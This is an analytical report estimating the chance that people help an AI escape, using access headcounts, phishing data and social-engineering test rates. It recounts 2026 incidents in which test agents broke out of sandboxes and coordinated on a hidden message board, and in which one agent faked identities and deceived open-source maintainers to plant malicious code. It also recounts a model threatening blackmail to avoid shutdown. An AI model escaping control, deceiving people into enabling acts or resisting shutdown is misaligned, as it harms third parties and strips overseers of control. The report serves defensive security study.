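# How the risk of human-enabled AI escape grows with the number of people who have access

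## What it means for a person to enable an AI's escape

Developers usually test advanced AI models in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer that limits what the model can reach. They also guard the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, because anyone with a copy and enough hardware can run the model. An AI system escapes when it gets outside the confines its operators have set, for instance by sending its weights to a computer elsewhere or by taking over machines and accounts that nobody gave it.

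An AI's escape is human-enabled if a person, knowingly or not, did something that made it possible. This enabling act might be approving a piece of code, copying the weights to a drive, or giving up a credential, which is a password, key or token that a computer accepts as proof of who is asking. Security specialists call it social engineering when someone deceives or pressures a person into such an act. Each person able to perform the enabling act is one more person an AI could try, so the risk depends in part on how many such people there are.

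### Escape through a software flaw

The best-documented escape so far did not require any person's cooperation. In July 2026, models undergoing internal cybersecurity tests at OpenAI got out of their sandboxes and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the sandboxes had no open connection to the internet but could fetch software packages from an internal server. The agents (models that work through many steps on their own) found flaws in that server and used them to reach the internet. They then exploited further flaws in Hugging Face's systems while looking for answers to the test they were taking. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, drawing on an outside review by researchers from METR and Redwood Research, reports that the agents also coordinated through a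 hidden message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages. They wrote those messages for one another, and OpenAI does not describe them persuading any employee or outsider to do anything.

People did contribute to the break-in, which makes it a useful borderline case. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents used credentials that were already exposed on the public internet. OpenAI also reports that on 27 June, eleven days before the agents got out and reached Hugging Face, staff traced odd network activity to one of the tests, and the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. Taken literally, the definition of human-enabled escape would include both lapses, as well as every misconfigured firewall. An estimate of how risk grows with access needs a narrower definition, limited to acts that the AI gets someone to perform through deceit, persuasion,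 payment or pressure. Neither lapse meets that definition, because the agents asked no one for the credentials and nobody had tried to influence the on-call staff.

### Unknowing and knowing help

A person unknowingly helps an AI escape when the AI has deceived them about what their action does. For example, a volunteer who maintains open-source software might approve a change because the AI has led them to believe it fixes a crash, when it actually installs malicious code.

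A person knowingly helps an AI escape when they understand what they are doing and do it anyway, out of conviction, sympathy, greed or fear. A test that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made public in June 2025 illustrates fear, and Bloch summarises it in *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*. In a fictional scenario, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4 control of a company email account. From the emails, the model could learn that an executive was having an affair and that he planned to shut the system down that day. It threatened to send proof of the affair to his wife and the board. An executive who gave in would have known what he was doing and why. The model made the threat to keep running, not to escape, but an AI could make the same threat to someone who holds a credential.

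The distinction between knowing and unknowing help matters for estimating the risk because the two leave different evidence and require different remedies. Teaching staff to recognise false messages may reduce unknowing help, but it does not stop an employee who helps knowingly.

### The AI Security Institute incident

The main real case of an AI trying to obtain an enabling act occurred between 25 and 28 July 2026, during a routine evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body that tests the most capable models. AISI's agents were supposed to find protected data on a simulated network as a cybersecurity challenge, but they targeted real people. AISI's *Incident Report* covers seven models and found unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in a single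 run.

In the most serious sequence of events, a Mythos 5 agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source program. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, the agent had wrongly concluded that this would give it control of a machine inside the exercise. The code needed approval from a maintainer, the person who decides what goes into the program. The agent invented several identities to press for approval and sent deceptive emails to the maintainer and a second developer.

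Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to put on his résumé, noticed the change and posted a public warning. The agent used two accounts to contradict him in detail. Demir told Reuters (2026) that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He checked the code again, with help from Anthropic's own Claude chatbot, and stood by the warning. The maintainer then rejected the change on security grounds.

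AISI's security team had meanwhile noticed unusual data leaving one of its test systems, and it shut down every run within an hour of the alert. The institute found no resulting real-world harm, but conceded that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. For example, a diagram from AISI's technical report, which Willison (2026) reproduces and describes, shows that the agent briefly had access to the isolated environment where a suspicious outsider tried out its code. Even this careful check gave the agent some access, though the isolation made that access useless.

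AISI gives caveats that affect what can be concluded from the case. It had deliberately opened internet access so that the agents could download tools and the test would reflect what a capable human attacker can do. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which block dangerous activity in the versions sold to the public. No agent broke out of its sandbox or tried to. Ciaran Martin, the founding head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, complained in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* that commentators were lumping different failures together: OpenAI's agents found a way out of containment, tests by Anthropic and Meta had an internet connection by accident, and AISI's had one by design.

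Although nothing escaped from AISI in July in the sense that something escaped from OpenAI, the case does involve the human part of the problem. An agent needed a particular person to do a particular thing, and it used deceit to try to make that happen, though nobody had told it to deceive anyone.

### One refusal, and hundreds of people to ask

The maintainer's refusal is reassuring about that maintainer but is very little evidence about people in general. Even if nineteen in twenty maintainers would have approved the code, a single trial would still end in refusal one time in twenty. This maintainer also had a warning from a stranger who had tested the code, and most targets of a deception get no such warning.

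Other maintainers seem to have given way. In May 2026 a developer on Fedora, a version of the Linux operating system, found that an apparently autonomous agent had been pestering the project. The news site LWN.net reported in *AI agent runs amok in Fedora and elsewhere* that the agent had persuaded maintainers to merge questionable code into the system's installer. This was probably not an escape, because Williamson (2026), writing on the project's mailing list, addressed the account's holder as the person responsible for the agent. It may simply have been somebody's badly supervised tool. Still, what looks like a machine persuaded people who could have refused.

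A large laboratory may have hundreds of people who can approve code or reach a valuable credential, so an AI that fails with one person can try another. The chance that at least one of them helps is simple to calculate from each person's individual chance if they decide independently, but harder to work out if they influence each other or share the same reasons for helping.

The arithmetic only starts, however, once an AI has begun to try. The full risk is a product of two factors:

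P(human-enabled escape) = P(attempt) × P(at least one person performs the enabling act, given an attempt)

The number of people with access affects the chance that an AI's attempt to get help escaping succeeds, and evidence about human behaviour can help estimate that chance. A phishing simulation, in which an employer sends its own staff mock scam emails, measures how people respond to a message, but not how often an AI would send one. Any estimate built from such evidence is therefore conditional on an attempt being made. A 5% chance of success per attempt comes to about 5% a year if the AI makes one attempt a year, and to zero if it makes none.

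### Why July 2026 gives no rate of attempts

AISI's counts are a poor basis for estimating the first factor. Of the 10 runs, one belonged to GPT-5.6 Sol and nine to Mythos 5, or about one in five of Mythos 5's 43 runs. But those nine were not separate decisions to deceive somebody. AISI found that the actions came mainly from one sustained effort by one agent, and that later agents discovered and reused accounts it had left behind. In a number of runs, a faulty prompt had also led the agent to believe that the task had no solution within the rules.

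The choice of denominator matters even more. After similar trouble, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts from its own records and found four incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. Both this count and AISI's nine in 43 are accurate, but most of Anthropic's transcripts gave the model little opportunity to gain such access, whereas AISI's runs gave it an open connection and a very hard task.

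In controlled tests at AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) placed eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the July case and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an uninvolved third party (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security*). Anthropic simulated one of its own incidents, a hacking exercise with no solution inside the permitted scope, and counted severely harmful actions. The two tests measured different outcomes, and neither measured exactly whether a model tried to manipulate a person, but the spread of results is instructive.

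| Model | AISI's July runs with unsanctioned actions | Järviniemi and colleagues: tried to deliver malicious code | Anthropic's replication: severely harmful action |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos 5 | 9 of 43 | 60% | about 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1 of 35 | 7% | no figure |
| Opus 5 | no figure | 1% | about 30% |
| Mythos 5.1 | no figure | 0.3% | about 30% |

GPT-6 Astra, a newer OpenAI model, reached 32% in AISI's scenarios, while Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 stayed at zero. But a score of zero depends on the setting. When Järviniemi and colleagues put GPT-5.5 into a replay of the July incident, at the point where the malicious change was ready to submit, it frequently continued the attack.

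Some models also suspect that they are being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it would behave properly, in only 2% of its runs. Anthropic's later models raised it far more often and attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell whether those models behave better or are just better at recognising tests. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results from its tools were fabricated, and a model that thinks its victims aren't real may attack more readily than it would outside a test.

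When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back from an attack, the main reason in their written reasoning was a practical obstacle. Järviniemi and colleagues infer that these models might act more often where acting is easier. If that holds for approaches to people, the two factors in the product are not independent, because giving more people the power to perform the enabling act could increase both the number of attempts and the chance that each succeeds.

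## Counting the people who matter and making the first calculation

The chance that an AI's attempt succeeds depends on how many people could perform the enabling act (n) and how likely each of them is to do it when the AI tries. An official list of who has permission can leave out people who could grant themselves that permission or borrow someone else's. They count towards n because an AI looking for help could approach them too.

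### Naming the act

The count has to start from a specific act, because different people can perform different acts. RAND (2024), an American research organisation, recommends a separate limit for each kind of access to model weights. At the third of its five security levels, which aims to stop criminal hackers and disloyal employees, no more than 20 people should be able to copy the weights. Up to 50 may work with them directly on an isolated network, and up to 100 may run their own code on them through a connection that restricts how much data comes out. A laboratory that followed this advice would have an official n of at most 20 for copying the weights, but its n for approving a change to the software that monitors its models could be much larger.

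Some ways of helping an AI escape require only knowledge. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND follow-up, that a company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but the know-how behind a model exists in code, documents, conversations and people's heads. If an AI needed only a description of how its monitoring works, the count would have to include everyone who knows how it works, and no permission list would identify them.

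### Who can act alone, and who could obtain the power

Once the act is clear, the next step is to list everyone who can perform it alone. If a second person must approve the act, this list may be empty. In May 2025, Anthropic announced protections for model weights that included two-party authorisation, and RAND wants at least two people to approve any update to sensitive code. RAND also warns about ways round such a rule, such as a feature that lets someone force a change through. Anyone who can use one can still act alone and belongs on the list.

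The next group is people who lack the power but could obtain it. A system administrator may be able to add a name to the list, or log in as somebody already on it. Help-desk staff can reset a listed person's credentials. Staff at the cloud company that hosts the model control the machines. Former employees count if nobody removed their access. *I'm Sorry Dave* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) reports that in 2023 Britain's national authority on personnel security adopted a new definition of an insider that includes anyone who previously had authorised access.

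Contractors and outside evaluators are easy to forget because they work for someone else. In April 2026 a small group from a private online forum got into Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model then in limited release, on the day the company announced it. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that they used the credentials of a forum member who worked for a contractor that does evaluations for Anthropic. No AI asked them to, so this was not a human-enabled escape, but an AI could have used the same contractor.

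The figures below are for an imaginary laboratory and show how an official list of 20 can hide a real headcount of 200.

| People who could get the weights copied | Number |
| --- | --- |
| On the official list | 20 |
| Administrators who can change the list or log in as someone on it | 25 |
| Help-desk staff who can reset a listed person's credentials | 40 |
| Engineers who can change the code that enforces the list | 50 |
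| Staff of the cloud provider who control the machines | 30 |
| Contractors and outside evaluators with working credentials | 20 |
| Former staff whose access nobody removed | 15 |
| Total, counting each person once | 200 |

Some of these people are less useful to an AI than others. A help-desk worker may need a manager's confirmation before resetting anything, and encryption may stop a cloud engineer from reading the weights. These limits are reasons to give them a lower chance of success than the people on the official list. Leaving them out sets their chance at zero, which is rarely justified.

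### Talking to the AI and acting for it

The number of people who use a model is usually far larger than the number who could help it escape. Anthropic initially gave about 40 companies access to Mythos Preview. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports an estimate by David Lindner, a security executive, that this meant thousands of people. Those people could ask the model questions, but this did not let them copy it. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, the lead author of RAND's report on weights, says that the whole public has access to the weights in some sense, but only through an interface that lets people run the model and nothing else.

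Contractors who misused their access to Anthropic's models ran into the same limit. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a few people at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to get a key that let them use models outside their assigned work. They had access to Mythos Preview for about two weeks. Anthropic reported that nobody took any weights.

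Ordinary users therefore don't count toward n in an estimate of the risk that someone copies the weights, but they would if the enabling act were something any user can do, such as running the AI's code on a computer with an open internet connection. An AI that is kept away from the people who can act may also still reach them. The agent in the AI Security Institute incident emailed a maintainer who had no connection with the test, and a user whom the AI has won over could pass a request to a colleague with more access.

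### How many people can reach the weights

Developers do not appear to publish their own counts, so the available figures come from outsiders and from recommendations. In the 80,000 Hours interview from 2024, Nevo said hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the laboratories that took security most seriously. Nevo thought this was far too many, but accepted that model developers, infrastructure engineers and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, need some form of access for their work.

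The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about how far to cut the number of people with access to the weights. Some insisted that the weights could not be secure unless the number fell to roughly the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unfeasible or unjustified. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, security at the leading companies is now broadly equivalent to RAND's third level. That judgement covers their security as a whole and doesn't establish that any of them limits the ability to copy the weights to 20 people.

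People who have read the same policy can arrive at very different counts of who has access. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the threats it promised to protect weights against in its safety policy. It defined them as insiders who have, or can request, access to systems that process the weights. Habryka, a critic writing on the forum LessWrong, had assumed this meant 50 to 100 people. When an Anthropic employee explained that the term could include people at partner companies, Habryka raised his guess to between 2,000 and 3,000. The employee disagreed, saying that most of the people who met the definition worked at Anthropic and that thousands of people at partners probably did not have authorised access to the weights. Habryka replied that the policy referred to access to the machines, which many more people have.

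Neither of them had a measured count, and they were partly counting different things. Someone who can walk up to a server belongs in n only if physical access is enough to get the weights out, and the two disagreed about how hard it would be to do that. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, as Williams and Freund describe in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The new version also recommends that the industry protect itself against insiders up to and including the chief executive, according to Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. An access list might well leave out the chief executive, even though the chief executive can tell the people on it what to do.

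### The basic formula

Suppose an AI tries to get one person to perform the enabling act and succeeds with probability p. The person fails to help with probability 1 − p. If two people decide independently, the chance that neither helps is (1 − p) × (1 − p), and for n people it is (1 − p)^n. The AI gets what it needs unless every one of them fails to help, so the chance that at least one person performs the act is

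P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 1%, the imaginary laboratory's risk is 18% if we count only the 20 people on the official list, and 87% if we count all 200.

Nevo uses the same calculation to argue for cutting access. Nevo says no chief executive has 50 employees whom they could trust with 98% confidence not to steal the weights. Even with 50 such people, the chance of a leak would be almost two-thirds. The implied 2% risk per person is illustrative and does not come from data. Nevo also gives no time period for it, so it isn't clear whether the two-thirds applies to a year or to a whole career.

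The formula assumes that everyone has the same p, that they decide independently, and that the AI makes one attempt on each of them. Unequal rates are easy to handle by multiplying together each person's chance of not helping, which gives the chance that nobody helps. Using the average rate makes the risk look slightly too low. If 100 people each have a 1% chance of helping, the risk is 63.4%. If ten of them have a 10% chance and the rest have none, the average is still 1% but the risk is 65.1%. Independence is harder to defend, since one convincing message sent to everybody can fool several people at once.

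The third assumption can fail in either direction. An AI that reaches only 30 people out of 200 before someone stops it has made 30 attempts, so n should be 30. Nevo describes recruiting insiders as a numbers game in which no organisation can reach every person, but that may be less true of an AI that can write to all of them in an afternoon.

### When a smaller headcount helps

The product np is the average number of people who would help if the AI tried everyone. While np is well below 1, the risk is almost equal to it, so doubling the number of people roughly doubles the risk. With 100 people and a p of one in a million, np is 0.0001 and the risk is about 0.01%.

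As np grows, two or more helpers become more likely, but the AI needs only one, so the extra helpers don't add to the risk. The risk is about 63% when np is 1 and about 95% when np is 3, and it can rise only slightly after that. Adding up the individual chances doesn't make sense when np is large, since 50 people at 10% each would come to 500%.

The risk reaches one half when the headcount is roughly 0.69 divided by p. The table gives that headcount for several values of p, along with the risk for groups of 100 and 50.

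| p per attempt | People needed for a risk of one half | Risk with 100 people | Risk with 50 people |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 7 | 99.997% | 99.5% |
| 2% | 35 | 87% | 64% |
| 1% | 69 | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 693 | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| One in a million | about 693,000 | 0.01% | 0.005% |

A laboratory that cuts its access list from 100 people to 50 therefore barely reduces its risk if p is 10%, because 50 is still many more people than the AI needs. At that rate, only a cut to a handful of people makes much difference, and even with three people the risk is 27%. If p is one in a million, the same cut halves the risk, though it was already very low.

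RAND's experts could have reached opposite conclusions simply because they imagined different values of p. Suppose a laboratory cuts access from 300 people to 20. If p is 10%, the risk falls from almost 100% to 88%, and a sceptic could fairly say that the disruption achieved little. If p is 2%, the risk falls from 99.8% to 33%, a very large gain. If p is 0.01%, it falls from 3% to 0.2%, so the laboratory removes most of the risk, but the risk was already small.

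The same calculation can test Lindner's opinion of the Mythos release, which was that one of the model's thousands of users would almost inevitably let an outsider in. If "thousands" means 3,000, a chance of one in a thousand per person makes that 95% likely. But this is the risk of someone sharing the use of a model, so it is weak evidence of how many would hand over the weights.

### Repeated attempts and person-years

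An AI that fails with someone may try again. If it makes k attempts on each of n people, and each attempt has the same chance of success, the formula becomes

P = 1 − (1 − p)^(nk)

With 50 people and a p of 0.1%, one attempt on each person gives a risk of 4.9%. One attempt a month on each person for a year gives 45%. In practice, p changes from one attempt to the next. Someone who recognises the first false message will be warier of the second and may report it, which could end the campaign. But the AI may also learn from each refusal what to say next time.

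Some evidence gives only the number of incidents among people who held access for a known time, without counting attempts. The natural unit is then the person-year, which is one person holding access for one year. If the rate is r per person-year and the total is Y person-years, the risk of at least one incident is 1 − (1 − r)^Y. Counting in person-years also accounts for a changing headcount. For example, 40 people with access for a full year and another 20 with access for six months add up to 50 person-years.

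Forgotten accounts also add to the risk. Suppose 20 people have access at any time, and the laboratory replaces ten of them at the end of each year. Over five years, the people in those jobs account for 100 person-years of access. If nobody removes the leavers' access, they add another 100. At a rate of 0.1% per person-year, that raises the five-year risk from 9.5% to 18%.

A common mistake is to use a per-attempt rate as a yearly rate. If an AI approaches someone every month and each attempt has a 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds within a year is 46%, so using 5% as the yearly rate understates the risk about ninefold. A related mistake is to multiply a yearly rate from past insider cases by the chance that an AI tries. That rate already reflects how often insiders were tempted or approached, so the multiplication counts this twice. However, those insiders mostly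 faced human recruiters or their own temptations, so the rate may need adjusting for an AI.

Another mistake is to use the size of the company as n. If only 20 people in a company of 5,000 can perform the enabling act, and p is 0.1%, counting all the staff gives a risk of 99%, while counting only those 20 gives 2%.

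## Base rates from phishing simulations

The formula for the risk that at least one person helps requires a value for p. For unknowing help, the largest set of data comes from phishing simulations, in which employers have sent staff tens of millions of test emails. Each email is one attempt on one person, so the results give a rate per attempt.

### What a simulation records

The security team, or a company it hires, sends staff a lure, a false message containing a link or an attachment. Staff know that such tests happen but not when. The link leads to a harmless page, which may ask for a username and password. Software logs whether each person opened the message, clicked the link, submitted a password or reported the message as suspicious.

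Far fewer people take the later steps in a phishing simulation than the earlier ones. Staff at one American university opened about 35% of the emails, clicked in 12% and submitted a password in 3% (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, 2026). A "failure rate" could refer to any of these steps, and it can be several times higher or lower depending on which one is counted.

Password submissions are the most useful step to count when estimating the risk of AI escape, because giving up a credential can itself enable an escape. Clicking a link usually doesn't, although a malicious page can sometimes attack the computer that opens it.

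### The UC San Diego Health experiment

The most careful experiment took place at UC San Diego Health, a large American hospital system. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, by Ho, Mirian and colleagues, analyses eight monthly tests run there between January and October 2023. The hospital randomly assigned 19,789 participants, including doctors, nurses and office staff, to five groups. People in the control group who clicked a link saw only an error page, while those in the other four groups saw different kinds of training material. A click counted as a failure, whatever the person did next.

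The hospital used ten lures from a vendor's library, and each person received one a month.

| Subject of the email | Recipients | Share who clicked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outlook account suspended | 4,931 | 1.82% |
| Login account compromised | 12,720 | 1.85% |
| Open enrolment for benefits | 14,691 | 7.62% |
| Shared document | 15,683 | 8.99% |
| Shared medical document | 18,438 | 9.20% |
| Document to sign | 23,526 | 9.63% |
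| Building evacuation plan | 17,359 | 10.33% |
| Speeding ticket | 17,676 | 18.60% |
| New dress code | 4,954 | 27.65% |
| New vacation policy | 17,923 | 30.80% |

The same workforce was therefore about 17 times as likely to click on the most successful lure as on the least successful. The average click rate, weighted by the number of recipients, was about 12.7%. Attackers choose which lure to send, so one who knows which lures work will do better than this average, while one who guesses badly may get almost no clicks.

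In the first month, 9.7% of staff clicked, and by the end of the eighth, 56% had clicked at least once. Because the 56% is cumulative, it would be far too high as a value of p for a single attempt, but it can be used to check the formula for repeated attempts. Staff received an average of about 7.5 emails each. If every email had an independent 12.7% chance of success, about 64% of staff would have clicked at least once. The actual figure was lower partly because some people clicked repeatedly while others never did. 3.5% of staff failed at least four tests, and one person failed all of them.

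### From a click to a password

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that counting clicks does not show how many people would have gone on to enter a password. Two earlier experiments by researchers at the Swiss university ETH Zurich did record that step.

 

The researchers ran each study with a large partner company. The first, *Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), followed 14,733 employees of a company with businesses in logistics, finance, transport and IT. Each employee received eight simulated phishing emails over 15 months. Employees clicked in 5.67% of cases and went on to do something dangerous, such as submitting a password or allowing an attached document to run code, in 4.14%. About a quarter of the employees did something dangerous at least once.

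Those averages include the two-thirds of employees who saw a warning above each email that it looked suspicious. Based on the counts that Lain and colleagues give for each group, employees who saw no warning clicked in about 10% of cases and did the dangerous thing in about 7.6%. Those who saw a warning did the dangerous thing in about 2.4%. An AI's message might or might not trigger such a warning, so both rates are useful.

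In the second, shorter experiment, run in 2021, Lain, Jost and colleagues (2024, *Content, Nudges and Incentives*) sent three test emails to each of 4,554 employees, and 1,174 of them submitted a password at least once. That is at least 8.6% per email, and the true rate is higher because some people submitted a password two or three times. The company did not store what people typed in either experiment, so a few of these "passwords" may have been nonsense.

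Commercial figures cover many more people but come with less detail about how the tests worked. Fortra, a security company, reports that of 14 million recipients in more than 7,500 campaigns, 5.42% clicked, 1.99% submitted a password and 10.5% reported the email. Rates differed greatly by industry. Bank staff completed a form in only 0.37% of cases and defence staff in 3.65%, though both groups were unusually good at reporting. Some of the industry figures look unreliable. In gaming, for example, Fortra lists twice as many people completing a form as clicking a link.

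In Fortra's overall figures, about 37% of clicks led to a submitted password, compared with 73% in the first Swiss experiment. The 73% is too high because, for the three emails with attachments, the company could not detect people who opened the file and went no further.

### Why KnowBe4 reports 33%

KnowBe4, a large seller of security training, reports in its *2026 Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2026) that 33.2% of employees fail before they receive any training. That is six times Fortra's click rate.

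Part of the gap may come from what counts as a failure. KnowBe4 includes replying to the email, opening an attachment and scanning a QR code as well as clicking, and divides all failures by all emails delivered. If 52 out of 100 people click and eight of them also enter data, the result is 60%, because those eight count twice. A second KnowBe4 measure counts each person once and gives 52%. Double counting can't explain most of the gap, though, because even if everyone who clicked had also entered data, removing the duplicates would leave about 17%, three times Fortra's rate. The benchmark may not count anyone twice, since KnowBe4's *Phishing by Industry Benchmarking Report* (2025) describes a nearly identical figure as the share of employees who clicked the link.

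The choice of lure is another possible cause, but the evidence for it is weak. KnowBe4's *Baseline Test Template Recommendations* suggests a generic email about changing a password for a customer's first test. Emails about account problems were the least successful at UC San Diego Health. But customers can choose a different template, and KnowBe4 does not publish results by template.

The population tested probably matters more. The 33% comes from the first test at organisations that have just signed up, before any KnowBe4 training. Staff at UC San Diego Health already took a security course every year, and the companies in the Swiss experiments had been running simulations before the research began. KnowBe4 (2026) reports a failure rate of 4.2% after a year of training and tests, close to Fortra's figure. An AI laboratory that trains and tests its staff is more like organisations with existing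 programmes than a new customer, so 33% is a poor starting point for it.

Some clicks may come from email security software, which often opens links to inspect them. Ho and colleagues had to remove clicks that came from Microsoft's systems. A benchmark that includes such clicks will be too high.

### How much training helps

KnowBe4 credits training for the fall from 33% to 4%, but it has no control group, so the fall could also come from easier lures, staff learning to recognise the tests, or careless customers dropping out. Easier lures alone could produce a change of that size, since a company that sent the vacation email in January and the Outlook email in December would appear to have cut its failure rate by 94%.

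In a study with a control group at UC San Diego Health, training had a small effect. Trained staff failed simulations 1.7 percentage points less often on average than the control group. For the vacation email, 31% of the control group clicked, compared with 30% to 32% of the trained groups. How recently someone had taken the annual security course made no detectable difference.

One reason is that only people who click see the training, and they completed only 24% of the sessions. More than half of the sessions lasted under ten seconds. People who completed an interactive lesson were 19% less likely to fail later, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

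The Swiss results are similar. In the first experiment, employees who saw a training page after a mistake took 2,730 dangerous actions, compared with 2,155 for those who did not. In a survey, 43% of participants who remembered the page said it had made them feel safe, so some may have become less careful. The second experiment found an improvement, but emails that only threatened compulsory training worked about as well as the training, so Lain and colleagues conclude that the benefit came from the reminder rather than the lesson. *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* (Rozema and Davis, 2025) also found training ineffective among 12,511 staff at an American financial technology firm.

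Compulsory training may work better. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (Tóth, Dubniczky et al., 2025) studied about 1,300 employees who had to complete a short course after each mistake. Their failure rate fell from 8.5% to about 4.2% over a year, but the study had no control group, which is also a weakness of KnowBe4's figures.

The control group at UC San Diego Health received the same monthly tests and annual course as everyone else, so the 1.7-point difference measures only the effect of the training page and doesn't show that regular testing is useless. For a laboratory that already tests its staff, however, a better training page would barely change the risk. Ho and colleagues estimate that training lowered the odds of failure by 9.5%. If 100 people can perform the enabling act and p is 2%, that reduction lowers the risk that at least one of them does so from 87% to 84%.

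### From phishing to helping an AI escape

These rates are probably too high for an AI's attempt to escape. Clicking a link is easier than most acts that would enable an escape, and even a stolen password may not be enough if the system also requires a physical security key. Copying model weights or approving a change to important code takes more steps, and each step gives the person time to become suspicious. None of the simulations in this section measured acts like these.

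The tests also bypassed the email filtering that real attackers face. UC San Diego Health set its filter to let the mock emails through. In two of the months, the settings were wrong for one group, and the filter caught nearly all of that group's emails. The published rates therefore apply only to messages that reach someone. This limit matters a great deal for an AI writing from outside, but less for one that staff already talk to at work, since its messages may never pass through an email filter.

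Most of the people tested were not security specialists, and Lain and colleagues doubt that their results carry over to software companies. But technical staff may not be much safer. In KnowBe4's 2025 figures, technology companies with more than 10,000 employees started at 40.6%, almost exactly the average for companies of that size. Tóth and colleagues studied employees at 20 digital and media businesses, including engineers but not the IT security department. These employees failed 5.1% of the tests, and 35.5% of the employees failed at least once. The most successful of the 31 lures, a fake notification from a tool that software teams use to track their work, fooled 36% of its recipients, though that figure is uncertain because only about 90 people received it.

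Employees who report a suspicious message can also cut an attack short. Lain and colleagues estimate that if 100 people at a company received the same phishing email, between 8 and 25 would report it, and the first report would probably arrive within five minutes. They base this on the speed of reports in the first Swiss experiment. Reporting reduces the number of people an AI can try one after another. It helps less against a message sent to everyone at once, because people who fall for phishing do so quickly. KnowBe4's 2025 report cites a Verizon finding that the median time to click is 21 seconds, with another 28 seconds to enter data.

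Other differences suggest that the rates are too low. The lures were generic. The Swiss emails in 2021 contained no information about the recipient and did not imitate any real colleague. Each test was a single message with no follow-up, whereas the agent in the AI Security Institute incident used several identities and kept pressing one maintainer. Finally, people who never opened the email count as having resisted it, but an AI already in conversation with someone has that person's attention.

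### A range for unknowing help

The rates for submitting a password, or doing something equally dangerous, are the closest match to an enabling act.

| Group | Rate per attempt |
| --- | --- |
| Bank staff, Fortra | 0.37% |
| All recipients, Fortra | 1.99% |
| Employees who saw a warning, Lain and colleagues (first experiment) | about 2.4% |
| Defence staff, Fortra | 3.65% |
| Employees who saw no warning, Lain and colleagues (first experiment) | about 7.6% |
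| All participants, Lain and colleagues (second experiment) | at least 8.6% |

A reasonable range for p is 0.4% to 10% per attempt, with 2% as a middle value. These values apply to a generic message that reaches the person and asks for something about as easy as giving up a password.

The low end is the rate for bank staff, who handle valuable accounts and report nearly a third of the test emails they receive. People with access to model weights might be just as careful. A lower figure would be hard to justify from this evidence, though it could be right for an act that takes several deliberate steps.

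The high end is slightly above the rates for unwarned employees in the Swiss experiments, to allow for an attacker who chooses a good lure. At UC San Diego Health, 30.8% of people clicked on the best lure. If 37% of them then gave a password, as in Fortra's figures, the rate would be about 11%, which is similar to the high end. Using the 73% from the first Swiss experiment instead would give 22%, but the 73% is inflated.

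If 20 people at a laboratory can perform the enabling act and each decides independently, trying each of them once has an 8% chance of succeeding with at least one at the low-end rate, 33% at the middle rate and 88% at the high-end rate. With 200 people, the chance is 55% even at the low-end rate.

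## Base rates from social-engineering tests by phone, in person and at the help desk

The range of 0.4% to 10% per attempt applies to a generic email. An AI that talks with someone is more like a caller or a visitor, so the closest evidence comes from social-engineering penetration tests. In these tests, an organisation hires people to try to get its staff to do something they should refuse, such as giving a stranger a password or letting a visitor into a locked room. The testers report who agreed and do no damage.

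Installing a program or changing a password for a caller is closer to an enabling act than clicking a phishing link is. The person has several minutes to think, often breaks a rule they know about, and gives the caller something an intruder could use at once.

The most useful figures come from academics and government auditors, who ran social-engineering tests and counted refusals as well as successes.

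### Office keys and unknown software at Twente

Jan-Willem Bullée and colleagues ran a series of tests on staff at their own university, Twente in the Netherlands. In *The persuasion and security awareness experiment* (2015), 31 testers visited 118 employees in their offices and asked for their keys. Among employees who had not been warned about such tricks, 62.5% handed over their keys, compared with 37% of those who had been warned. Whether the visitor seemed to have authority made no significant difference. In a related test at Twente, *Physical location of smart key activators*, 58.6% gave up their keys. Bullée says in the University of Twente's *UT researcher attacks colleagues* (2017) that people often handed over the whole bunch, including their home and car keys.

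In a second experiment, reported in *Telephone-based social engineering attacks* (Bullée, Montoya and colleagues, 2016), four students phoned 48 doctoral candidates, postdoctoral researchers and junior professors at the university. These researchers are probably more like an AI laboratory's research staff than hospital or bank employees are. The callers told each person that there was a problem with their computer and asked them to download and run a program from an unfamiliar website. Some of the 48 had received a leaflet about scams and a card holder with a printed reminder one or two weeks earlier.

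| Group | People called | Ran the program | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 26 | 12 | 46% |
| Warning one week earlier | 11 | 1 | 9% |
| Warning two weeks earlier | 11 | 6 | 55% |

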